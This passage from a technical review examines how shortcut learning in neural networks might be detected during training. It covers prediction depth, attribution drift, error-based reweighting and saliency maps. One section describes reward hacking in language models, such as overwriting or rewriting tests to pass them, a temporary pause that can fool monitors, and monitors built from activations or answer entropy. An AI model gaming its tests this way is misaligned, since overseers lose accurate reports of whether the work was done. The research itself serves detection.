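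Narrowing is much weaker evidence of mastery in a network than in a person. People may narrow their attention only once they have mastered a task, as in Rehder and Hoffman's category-learning study. A network can narrow the evidence it uses while still making many errors, because one cue is reducing the loss faster than the others.

People weigh effort against mistakes. *Transferring control demands across incidental learning tasks* describes an experiment in which people checking letter strings skipped parts of them more often when skipping caused few errors. Networks respond to errors too, which is why exceptions in the training data help them stop relying on shortcuts. But people can also learn more generally that shortcuts exist. Gaschler and colleagues cite a study in which people who had worked on one task with a shortcut were more likely to find and use a different one in the next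 task, even though the two tasks shared no stimuli or responses.

Prior knowledge affects which cue seems easy. Li and colleagues note that image networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape, so a network may classify a hairless cat as an elephant because of the cat's skin. A developer who asks which cue a person would find easiest may look for the wrong shortcut. The dot experiment avoided this problem only because the researchers gave the networks motion and colour as two ready-made numbers.

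Instructions create a further difference. Gaschler, Ditsche-Klein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* that instructions save people from having to discover what is relevant, but may also lead them to neglect other cues that would work. The students who checked only part of each letter string knew they were departing from their instructions. A network trained on labelled examples usually receives no instructions beyond the labels, so when it adopts a shortcut that fits them, it is still doing the task as the training defined it.

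The inference from human experts to networks is the least secure of all. Researchers identify experts by their record, such as chess ratings or years of professional work, and then examine where they look. Many experts have also chosen what to practise and have seen their judgements fail on unfamiliar cases. A network partway through training has no comparable record, and its developers chose its examples. Using evidence as narrowly as an expert does is not, on its own, a reason to think the network has acquired an expert's skill.

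## Can measurements during training warn of a shortcut?

A network partway through training has no track record, so researchers have looked for warning signs during training. They have measured how many layers a network needs to classify an image, how fast its attributions change, how its confidence and weights develop, and which examples it gets wrong early on. Most of these measurements responded to a shortcut in at least one experiment. But in nearly every case, the researchers had planted the shortcut or already knew about it, and a developer needs a signal that works without that knowledge.

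### How many layers does an image need?

Early layers of a deep network tend to pick up easy cues, and later layers harder ones. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) uses this to look for shortcuts. If a task should be hard but the network settles on a class for many images in its first few layers, it may be relying on a shortcut.

Their measure is prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021. The procedure for one image is as follows:

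1. Run a sample of training images through the network and save the numbers that each layer produces.
2. Run the new image through the network. At each layer, find the 29 training images whose numbers are closest to its own.
3. Let these neighbours vote on the class.
4. Find the earliest layer from which the vote stays the same up to the last layer. The position of this layer is the image's prediction depth.

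For example, if the votes in a six-layer network are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, the prediction depth is 4. In a partly trained network, the vote may still be close to a tie in the final layers. Murali and colleagues call the depth undefined if one class gets between 40% and 60% of the vote in any of the last three layers.

They used prediction depth to test the idea that a spurious cue does harm only if it is easier than the core cue. Each image consisted of one picture above another. The bottom picture was the core cue and the top one was spurious, though both matched the label perfectly in training. After training a ResNet-18 on these pairs, they blanked out the top picture to see whether the network could classify the bottom one alone. The numbers in brackets are the average prediction depths for each kind of picture.

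| Spurious picture | Core picture | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with the core picture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Vehicle photograph (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Vehicle photograph (6.8) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
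| Character with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

Guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy. The networks therefore learned nothing usable about the clothing when it appeared with an easier digit, but learned it almost perfectly when the spurious picture was harder. Accuracy on the complete images was about 99% or higher in every case, so it could not be used to tell these cases apart.

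Depth can predict the outcome when one cue is much harder than the other, but not when the two are close in difficulty, as in the last row. The average there is 68.78%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across four runs, and which cue a network learned depended on its random starting weights.

The claim that only easier cues do harm is also too strong. It is partly true by definition, because Murali and colleagues call a spurious cue harmful if breaking its link with the label makes the task harder for the network. In their paired images, the core cue never failed, so a network could fit the labels without learning a harder spurious cue. When Marty and colleagues made the core cue unreliable by flipping some labels, networks with enough data shifted to a more complicated spurious cue that fitted the labels better. Such a shortcut would probably have a high prediction depth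 and look like sound learning.

### Shallow depth on real images

Murali and colleagues also looked at the distribution of depths across whole datasets. When they added a white patch whose position indicated the class to images of Japanese characters, the average depth dropped from about 5 to 1. The network trained on these images correctly classified only about 8% of characters without the patch, compared with 98% for a network trained on the original images.

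They then studied two networks trained on chest X-rays, one to detect COVID-19 and the other to detect pneumonia. In the datasets, the diseased and healthy images came mostly or entirely from different sources. Both networks had 121 layers, but many images had depths between 1 and 4. Grad-CAM maps for the fourth layer showed that the networks were using areas outside the lungs.

The most realistic case was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a tube called a chest drain, so a network that detects the tube will mostly find patients already being treated. After one epoch, the depths had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 hardly changed afterwards, while images whose depth had been undefined gradually joined the peak at layer 88. Grad-CAM maps of the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. The finished network would score a random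 diseased patient above a random healthy one 94% of the time if the diseased patient had a drain, and 74% of the time if not.

In all these experiments, the suspicious peak appeared within two epochs. This is the best evidence that a measurement can pick up a shortcut early, but interpreting the measurement depends on knowing how hard the task should be. Handwritten digits have an average depth of only 2.2 because their shapes are easy to recognise, so a shallow peak shows that a cue is easy, but not necessarily that it is spurious. Murali and colleagues were suspicious of the pneumothorax network because radiologists find the diagnosis difficult. They then needed a person to look at the heat maps and recognise a drain.

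Murali and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of cows and birds, with 90% of the animals in their usual setting. The depths peaked at the first layer, and the network was only 59.9% accurate when they swapped the settings. Training on equal numbers of each animal in each setting shifted the depths towards later layers and raised accuracy to 80.2%. This supports the measure, although a developer who could assemble the balanced photographs would already know about the shortcut. They do not report how often soundly trained networks produce suspicious peaks, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

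A related method measures a network's confidence at each layer, using small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on nearly the same chest X-rays, one set with a planted shortcut and one without. The pattern of confidence across layers depended on the type of shortcut, probably because a shortcut spread across the whole image requires less processing than one confined to a small area. A confidence threshold that works for one type could therefore miss another.

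### When attributions stop changing

Prediction depth shows how early a network settles on an answer, but not which parts of the input it used. Dhayalkar follows the attributions themselves from one epoch to the next. For each text x, the method converts the token attributions into shares p(x), as for the effective number of cues. The explanation drift of that text at epoch t is

dₜ(x) = 1 − ρ(pₜ(x), pₜ₋₁(x))

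where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the tokens from most to least important. Drift is 0 if the order stays the same and 2 if it reverses. The drift of the whole network, Dₜ, is the average over a fixed set of 500 validation texts.

Dhayalkar then looks for a "reasoning stabilization point", after which drift stays low. With a window of two epochs, it is the earliest t for which

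(Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁) / 2 ≤ τ

and the threshold τ is the median of all the drift values in the run.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs. One task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and the other to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Each task had two versions, one with clean texts and one with texts that contained planted markers. This made eight settings with three runs each, and the stabilisation point was epoch 3 in every run. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that attributions settle early.

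However, the formula gives epoch 3 for any five-epoch run in which drift falls steadily. Five epochs produce four drift values, D₂ to D₅, and the median of four values is the average of the middle two. If drift keeps falling, these are D₃ and D₄. The window that starts at epoch 2 averages D₂ and D₃, which must exceed the threshold because D₂ is larger than D₄. The window that starts at epoch 3 averages D₃ and D₄, which is exactly the threshold, so it passes. Two hypothetical runs illustrate the problem:

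| Run | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | D₅ | Threshold | Average from epoch 2 | Average from epoch 3 | Stabilisation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles quickly | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.35 | 0.075 | 3 |
| Keeps changing | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 3 |

In the second run, the order of important tokens changes almost as much at the end as at the beginning, yet it "stabilises" at the same epoch as in the first run. The stabilisation point therefore cannot distinguish clean from contaminated training or show when the evidence settled. It would also come too late for a warning, because the threshold includes the drift of the final epoch and cannot be calculated until training ends.

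Drift does not measure concentration either. Suppose four tokens have shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 after one epoch and 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 after the next. The order is the same, so drift is zero, although the effective number of cues has fallen from 3.6 to 1.7.

The measurement that did expose the shortcut was the attribution mass on the planted marker:

Mₜ = average over texts of the marker's share pₜ

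Dhayalkar computed this on 200 training texts that contained a marker. In the plotted runs, the value rose to a peak near epoch 3, showing that the models had come to rely on the marker. But the calculation requires knowing which token to add up.

The validation texts contained no markers, so the models could not use the shortcut on them. Accuracy on these texts therefore gives some idea of how much harm the shortcut did.

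| Model and task | Peak accuracy after clean training | Peak accuracy after training with markers | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 91.21% | 89.87% | 1.34 |
| DistilBERT, questions | 88.91% | 84.56% | 4.35 |
| MiniLM, film reviews | 92.09% | 90.63% | 1.46 |
| MiniLM, questions | 91.39% | 88.82% | 2.57 |

The models had learned a lot about the texts as well as the markers, perhaps because about a fifth of the training texts had no marker. A developer with only the contaminated data would not have seen even these small falls, because they would have no clean run for comparison and their validation texts would normally contain the same markers.

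In other studies that track attribution to a shortcut, the researchers also knew its location in advance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a series of networks, each with a patch added to a larger share of the dog photographs. As that share grew, more of the most important pixels lay inside the patch, and the networks more often classified ships with the patch as dogs. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used integrated gradients to track attribution to core, spurious and irrelevant pixels separately throughout training. Networks trained with larger learning rates tended to rely more on the core pixels. These measurements help researchers study how shortcuts develop, but they cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has labelled.

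### Forecasting when accuracy will fall

Monin tries to predict a fall in out-of-distribution accuracy from ordinary training statistics, without using attributions. A small convolutional network was trained to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A coloured pixel in the corner of each training image revealed the answer, and the out-of-distribution images were the same digits without the pixel. In many runs, the network did about equally well on both sets at first, and a gap appeared only later.

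Monin counted a run as degraded once the gap exceeded 5 percentage points and stayed above that level for at least 81 of the next 90 steps. The predictor had to say, at each step, whether this would happen within the next 200 steps. It used nine quantities:

- the loss and accuracy on the current batch
- the size of the gradient and the size of the weights
- how far the weights had moved in the last step and since the start
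- the network's average confidence, its confidence on correct answers, and the entropy of its predictions

For each quantity, Monin calculated the current value and the average, standard deviation and slope over the last 100 steps. A logistic regression took a weighted sum of the resulting 36 numbers and converted it into a probability. In the main test, half the moments were within 200 steps of degradation and half were earlier, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The false-alarm column shows the average share of moments that the predictor flagged in runs with no observed degradation.

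| Information used | Accuracy on new runs of the same network | Accuracy on another architecture | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities, with all four summaries | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| All nine, averages only | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.09–0.13 |
| All nine, current values only | 0.63 | – | 0.75–0.82 |
| Confidence and entropy only | 0.66 | 0.65 | – |
| Weights and gradients only | 0.65 | 0.38 | – |
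| Number of training steps only | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

The recent history of a run was much more informative than a single reading, which produced false alarms most of the time. Two further sets of runs of the same network reached accuracies of 0.72 and 0.71 using all the information, so the main result was not due to a lucky split. Removing the loss and accuracy from the inputs lowered the main result only to 0.71.

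The forecast transferred poorly to a different architecture, a small network without convolutional layers. The sizes of weights and gradients vary between networks, and a predictor that used only these did worse than guessing. Confidence and entropy mean the same thing in both architectures and kept nearly all of their modest predictive value. Every run that Monin used from the second architecture degraded, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown.

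Several choices made the prediction task easier than the one a developer would face. Monin left out runs that degraded before 500 steps, less than half an epoch, where an alarm would have had the least time to work. Every network also trained on images with the coloured pixel, so the predictor learned to distinguish networks that would soon fail from those not yet close to failing. Nobody tested whether it would raise false alarms while a network learned from clean images. Fitting the predictor also required earlier runs in which the moment of failure was known.

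The predictor makes a new forecast at every step, so even a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about 350 false warnings on average in a run of 12,000 steps. Many of them would probably fall close together.

The entropy in this study measures how uncertain the network is about the answer, not how evenly its attribution is spread across cues. A network that gives one class a probability of 99% has a prediction entropy of only 0.06, but if it reached that answer by weighting five cues equally, its attribution entropy is 1.61. A network can also base an uncertain answer on a single cue. Monin's results therefore show that growing confidence in the answer can help forecast failure, but not whether growing concentration of evidence would also help.

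### Finding the exceptions from early errors

A network that has adopted a shortcut should get the exceptions wrong, such as cows on sand. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the two-round methods described earlier, which list the examples a briefly trained network gets wrong and give them more weight in a second round. Its method raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on the celebrity photographs.

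The error lists contained most of the worst-affected group, but also a great many other examples:

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Share of the worst group on the error list | Worst group's share of the error list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| Pairs of sentences | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| Online comments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

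A developer who looked through 100 examples from each list would find about 19 worst-group examples in the Waterbirds list but only about two in the sentence list. Networks also make early errors on rare classes. Only 23% of the training images showed waterbirds, and waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common on the error list as in the training data, although the background should have helped the network with them.

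The method also requires some knowledge of the shortcut. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and other settings by checking accuracy on a validation set with labelled groups. When they used average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group was only 62.5% for Waterbirds and 40.6% for the celebrity photographs. On Waterbirds, the best time to collect errors was between epochs 40 and 60, which is not especially early.

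Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, find the exceptions sooner by looking at the size of the network's output as well as whether the answer is right. They build on a proof by Hu and colleagues (2020) that a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. Yang and colleagues used this to prove that, if a class makes up a share q of the data, the contributions to its output at first grow in proportion to

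core cue: s(core)² × q

spurious cue: s(spurious)² × (n(same) − n(other)) / n

Here s is the strength of a cue, n(same) and n(other) are the numbers of examples inside and outside the class that have the spurious cue, and n is the size of the dataset.

Suppose there are 500 cows and 500 camels, with 475 cows and 25 camels on grass and the rest on sand. If the background is twice as strong as the animal, the animal contributes 0.5 and the background contributes 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. A cow on grass gets an output of 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3, while a cow on sand gets 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. These outputs are easy to tell apart, even though training has barely begun. If the background is only half as strong as the animal, the outputs are about 0.61 and 0.39, and random variation between images could hide the difference.

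The resulting method, SPARE, trains a network for an epoch or two, sorts the outputs within each class into clusters, and samples the smaller clusters more often. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on the celebrity photographs. The advantage was larger on car images with two spurious cues, the background and a nearby object. SPARE reached 76.9% there, against 55.8% for Just Train Twice, which tended to reduce reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on the other.

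Yang and colleagues also searched for a shortcut they had not planted. They trained a network from scratch on part of ImageNet and inspected the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network classified many frogs as insects because it had linked green leaves with insects, as the insect clusters at epoch 8 showed. Grad-CAM maps confirmed that it still relied on leaves at the end of training. The researchers then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE had recovered 92.8% of the exceptions, compared with 82.6% for Just Train Twice. Accuracy on the frog exceptions rose from 80.8% to 92.3%.

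Of these studies, this one comes closest to what a developer needs, because it found a real shortcut during training that nobody had described in advance. But a person had to look at the pictures to identify the leaves. Clusters can also form for harmless reasons, such as when a class contains both easy and difficult examples. The method chooses the number of clusters by how well they separate. This test requires at least two clusters, so the method will divide a class even when there is no shortcut.

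All methods of this kind need exceptions in the training data. If every cow stood on grass, there would be no unusual outputs or errors for them to collect. Qiu and colleagues found that these methods are also unreliable when the spurious cue is about as hard to learn as the core one.

### Tests on large language models

Most of the recent tests on large language models concern reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. A model hacks the reward if it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by overwriting the tests that check its program.

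Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict the training step at which at least half of a model's attempts would be hacks. Their simulator gives each programming problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It repeatedly samples attempts and updates the probabilities, following patterns learned from ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used the simulator on a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes that were not used to build it.

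The simulator's predictions of when hacking would begin had a median error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when the researchers estimated the typical onset from five real runs of the same recipe. The simulator also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed order. How often a model hacked before training did not determine the onset, and some models that rarely hacked at first soon did so more often. As in Monin's experiment, a single early measurement was a poor predictor. But Deng and colleagues needed a detector for the hacks and examples of earlier runs, so their forecast covers only known loopholes.

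A temporary pause in shortcut attempts can also mislead a monitor. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that first tried and failed to rewrite the tests, then went back to solving the problems properly, and later rewrote the tests successfully. A check during the middle phase would have found nothing wrong.

Large gradients during fine-tuning may also warn of a shortcut. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for spurious factors without labels by assuming that they are unlikely under the pretrained model and therefore produce large gradients. This assumption is plausible when fine-tuning links an ordinary task to a harmful persona, because earlier training made that combination unlikely. The method would probably miss a shortcut that is already likely under the pretrained model, such as a link between negative words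 and contradiction.

Other tests monitor a model while it writes an answer, after training has finished. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided a model's written reasoning into steps and measured the entropy of its possible final answers after each one. They created shortcuts with hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and with faulty scoring that accepted any number divisible by 5. For the hints, they counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. Because this is an intervention test, its labels are more convincing than a judgement of how the reasoning reads.

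Models that took a shortcut tended to settle on an answer early, while sound reasoning narrowed the possibilities more gradually. In one model with 3 billion parameters, a random shortcut answer scored as more suspicious than a random sound one 87% of the time for hidden hints in mathematics, but only 64% of the time for open hints in programming, compared with 50% for guessing. Concentration on an answer, rather than on a cue, therefore helps to detect shortcuts here. However, a model might also settle early because it finds a question easy, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept only challenging mathematics questions.

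*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often appear in a model's internal activity before they appear in its final output. The timing differed between models, and the tests used a single benchmark. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows that early warning needs a separate test, because a signal can be excellent at recognising failures but nearly useless for anticipating them. For the model Apertus, entropy over a moving window of text separated failed responses from sound ones almost perfectly but gave early warning of only about 4% of the failures. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity gave early warning of 46%.

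### Does concentration itself give a warning?

None of these studies shows that the concentration of evidence can warn of a shortcut. Researchers would have to track the effective number of cues, or a similar measure, in runs that end up relying on a shortcut and in comparable runs that end up relying on a core cue, and find a difference early enough to act on. The closest studies instead measured which cue received the attribution, how much the order of cues changed, or how certain the network was of its answer.

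The limited evidence on concentration suggests that it is not a reliable warning of a shortcut. Terzieva and colleagues found that attribution entropy fell both in networks that generalised well and in networks that overfitted. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports an experiment in which researchers pushed a network's attention towards the correct pattern. On the hardest version of one task, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the network with the added push learned the task in under 1,000. Rapid concentration can therefore make sound learning possible, and an alarm that stopped training in response to it would have ended this successful run.

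The speed of narrowing could still give some warning of a shortcut, because networks usually learn easy cues first and many shortcuts are easy. But speed would measure only indirectly how easy a cue is. Prediction depth measures this more directly, but someone who knows the task still has to judge whether an easy cue is the right one.

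## Can maps of a network's evidence be trusted to reveal a shortcut?

In several of the studies above, a person identified the shortcut by recognising a chest drain or green leaves in a heat map. This works only if the map shows what the network used and the shortcut has a location that a map can show, and either condition can fail.

### Does the map change when the network does?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same after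 either change, it cannot show what the network learned in training.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive slopes as it works back through the ReLU neurons, failed. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Edges can appear even in the map of a one-layer network with a random filter, because the slope at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active, and this pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge.

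Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After randomisation, their maps still showed the outline of a bird. The signs of the attributions changed almost immediately, but the order of the pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. Both methods multiply by the input, so their maps retain structure from the image itself.

This matters for the effective number of cues, which ignores the signs of the scores. Suppose 100 of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit are not black. Gradient times input gives the other 684 a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the effective number cannot exceed 100 even in an untrained network. Black pixels can therefore make evidence use look narrow in any single measurement, but they cannot explain a fall in entropy on a fixed set of images, such as the one Terzieva and colleagues found.

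*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the task. In a picture of a single bird, a map of the edges and a map of the evidence may look alike. The paper used images containing several objects and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. However, a map that passes by responding to training can still highlight things the network does not use.

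### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps help a developer who does not know which shortcut to expect. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a spurious cue to one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

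To establish which networks relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that a network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. They then compared maps using a similarity index on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The table gives results for the tag.

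| Maps compared | Hands, gradient | Hands, integrated gradients | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

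The maps highlighted the tag both for a spurious network that used it and for a normal network that did not. For dogs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the spurious network's. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network was using it.

The last row covers a developer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut in this case. The low scores show that the two networks' maps differed, but the developer would have no normal network for comparison, and the maps cannot highlight a tag that is absent from the images. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

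The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the spurious classifier, the median was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3 among people who also saw attribution maps, whether or not they had received a warning about possible spurious cues. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a user-specified concept.

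*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious cues. It proposes a score that is comparable across all types of explanation, whereas the 2022 experiments used different measures for maps, concepts and influential training examples.

### Comparing maps across three networks

One way to rely less on human eyesight is to compare maps statistically. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced a method called OSCAR, which tests whether a network relies on cues to an attribute such as sex, even if nobody can see those cues. It needs three networks: the one under test, a baseline trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. The procedure is as follows:

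1. Compute attribution maps for all three networks on the same test images.
2. Divide each image into regions and rank them by their average attribution.
3. Take each region's median rank across the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Calculate how far the tested network's ranking agrees with the sex network's, beyond what the baseline explains.

The last step is a partial correlation. With T for the tested network, S for the sex network and B for the baseline, it is

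(r(TS) − r(TB) × r(SB)) / √((1 − r(TB)²) × (1 − r(SB)²))

Suppose T and S correlate at 0.8, but each correlates with B at 0.9, perhaps because all three networks use the middle of the face. The partial correlation between T and S, controlling for B, is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19 = −0.05, so their apparent agreement disappears.

Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. All but 50 of the 10,000 training images showed a blond woman or a man with other hair. The partial correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 for one architecture and about 0.85 for another. It was 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%, the correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays.

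When the researchers weakened the influence of the regions OSCAR's maps had identified, one network's accuracy on the worst-performing group of celebrity photographs rose from 21% to 75%. Shifting the same weights to the wrong places gave no average improvement, which suggests that the maps had located regions that mattered. But on chest X-rays, the same architecture improved only from 26% to 30%. Achara and colleagues suggest that the cues to sex in X-rays are spread across the image, for instance as shadows from breast tissue, but they are not certain.

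OSCAR does not require the shortcut's location to be marked, but someone must name the attribute, label it and collect enough balanced data for the baseline. The images must also be aligned so that a given region corresponds to the same thing in each. Because OSCAR uses ranks, it measures where the evidence lies but not how concentrated it is.

### Letting other models name the cue

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, come closer to finding a shortcut that nobody has named. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. In each biased dataset, one target sound always occurred with a second sound, such as applause with laughter.

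For each clip, the researchers silenced tenth-of-a-second segments to find which ones affected the classifier's output, and kept roughly the most important 10%. Six audio-language models then described what remained. A text model looked for recurring concepts in the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and the researchers kept a concept if at least three of the six models supported it. Each accuracy figure below is the average of the accuracy on the target sound and the accuracy on all other sounds.

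| Target and companion | Accuracy with companion | Accuracy without | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

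The fall in accuracy shows that four of the classifiers had learned a shortcut. The method clearly identified three of these shortcuts but labeled the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", although one of the six audio models identified it as wind. The method did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use one.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted a classifier without a shortcut as a success if its concepts included the target sound, regardless of what other concepts appeared. The concepts for the applause classifier trained without laughter also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers trace the first two to real sounds in the clips and the third to an error by the audio models, but a developer would have had to investigate all three. Even so, reading a short list of named concepts is easier than searching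 hundreds of maps for something unfamiliar.

### Shortcuts that cover the whole image

Even a perfectly faithful map may not reveal a shortcut that has no particular location. Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different spacings and directions, called frequencies. Each wave covers the whole image, so removing one changes pixels everywhere. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* that networks can classify some objects using a small set of these waves.

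One study removed each frequency in turn from images of a class and measured how much the loss rose. It then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most, applied the same filter to every test image and recorded the network's predictions. If the network relies on a frequency shortcut, it should still recognise filtered images of that class, but also misclassify some filtered images from other classes as that class.

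| Network and class | Recognised in full images | Recognised after filtering | Other filtered images mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18, wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG16, container ship | 96% | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 trained on images with altered textures, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

The filtered images look unnatural, and a network must assign each one to some class, so some of the mistakes may only reflect the class it defaults to for unfamiliar images. The difference between classes is more convincing evidence, since the same ResNet-18 recognised most filtered zebras but no filtered wagons.

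The shortcut for zebras seems to be texture. The network called a picture of a person in zebra-patterned clothes a zebra with over 99% confidence. It called a horse an ox, but it called a blend of 60% horse and 40% zebra cloth a zebra with 97% confidence. An attribution map would be little help here because stripes cover the animal's body, so a map that highlights the body could come from a network that uses either shape or stripes. ResNet-18 also learned to identify zebras unusually early, within the first 1,200 steps, so a cue can be easy to learn even when it covers a large area.

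A shortcut of this kind can also work on new data. Wang and colleagues tested the networks on paintings, sketches, toys and other images of related objects. ResNet-18 labelled 43% of fishing vessels as container ships, which counted as correct, while its average accuracy across all classes was 37%. They attribute this to similar textures and call it an illusion of generalisation. They also counted "zebra" as correct for horses, but the network gave that label only 3% of the time. This low score is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a network that had learned to recognise zebras accurately should not label a horse as one.

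An invented example shows how badly concentration can mislead. Divide an X-ray into 16 regions. One network detects a fracture, a core cue, and gives 85% of its attribution to the region containing it and 1% to each of the others. Another recognises the faint grain left by one hospital's scanner and spreads its attribution evenly over all 16 regions. The shares can also be counted over 16 frequency bands instead of regions. A tiny spot contains nearly every frequency, while a regular grain contains few, so the results are roughly reversed:

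| Network | Type of cue | Effective number of regions | Effective number of frequency bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the fracture | Core | 2.3 | 16 |
| Detects the scanner's grain | Spurious | 16 | 2.3 |

A test that measured how narrow the evidence is by counting regions would flag the network without the shortcut and pass the one with it. Counting frequencies instead would get this example right but would miss a shortcut based on a small hospital tag. No single way of dividing up the input works for every shortcut.

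### Where a shortcut sits inside a network

Researchers could instead measure concentration over a network's internal units. To do that, they need to know where the shortcut arises. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on biased images while training the others on clean ones. They measured harm as the extra errors that biased training causes on clean test images, and split it in two ways:

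- **Encoding** is the harm that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean images, although the later blocks still learn from biased ones.
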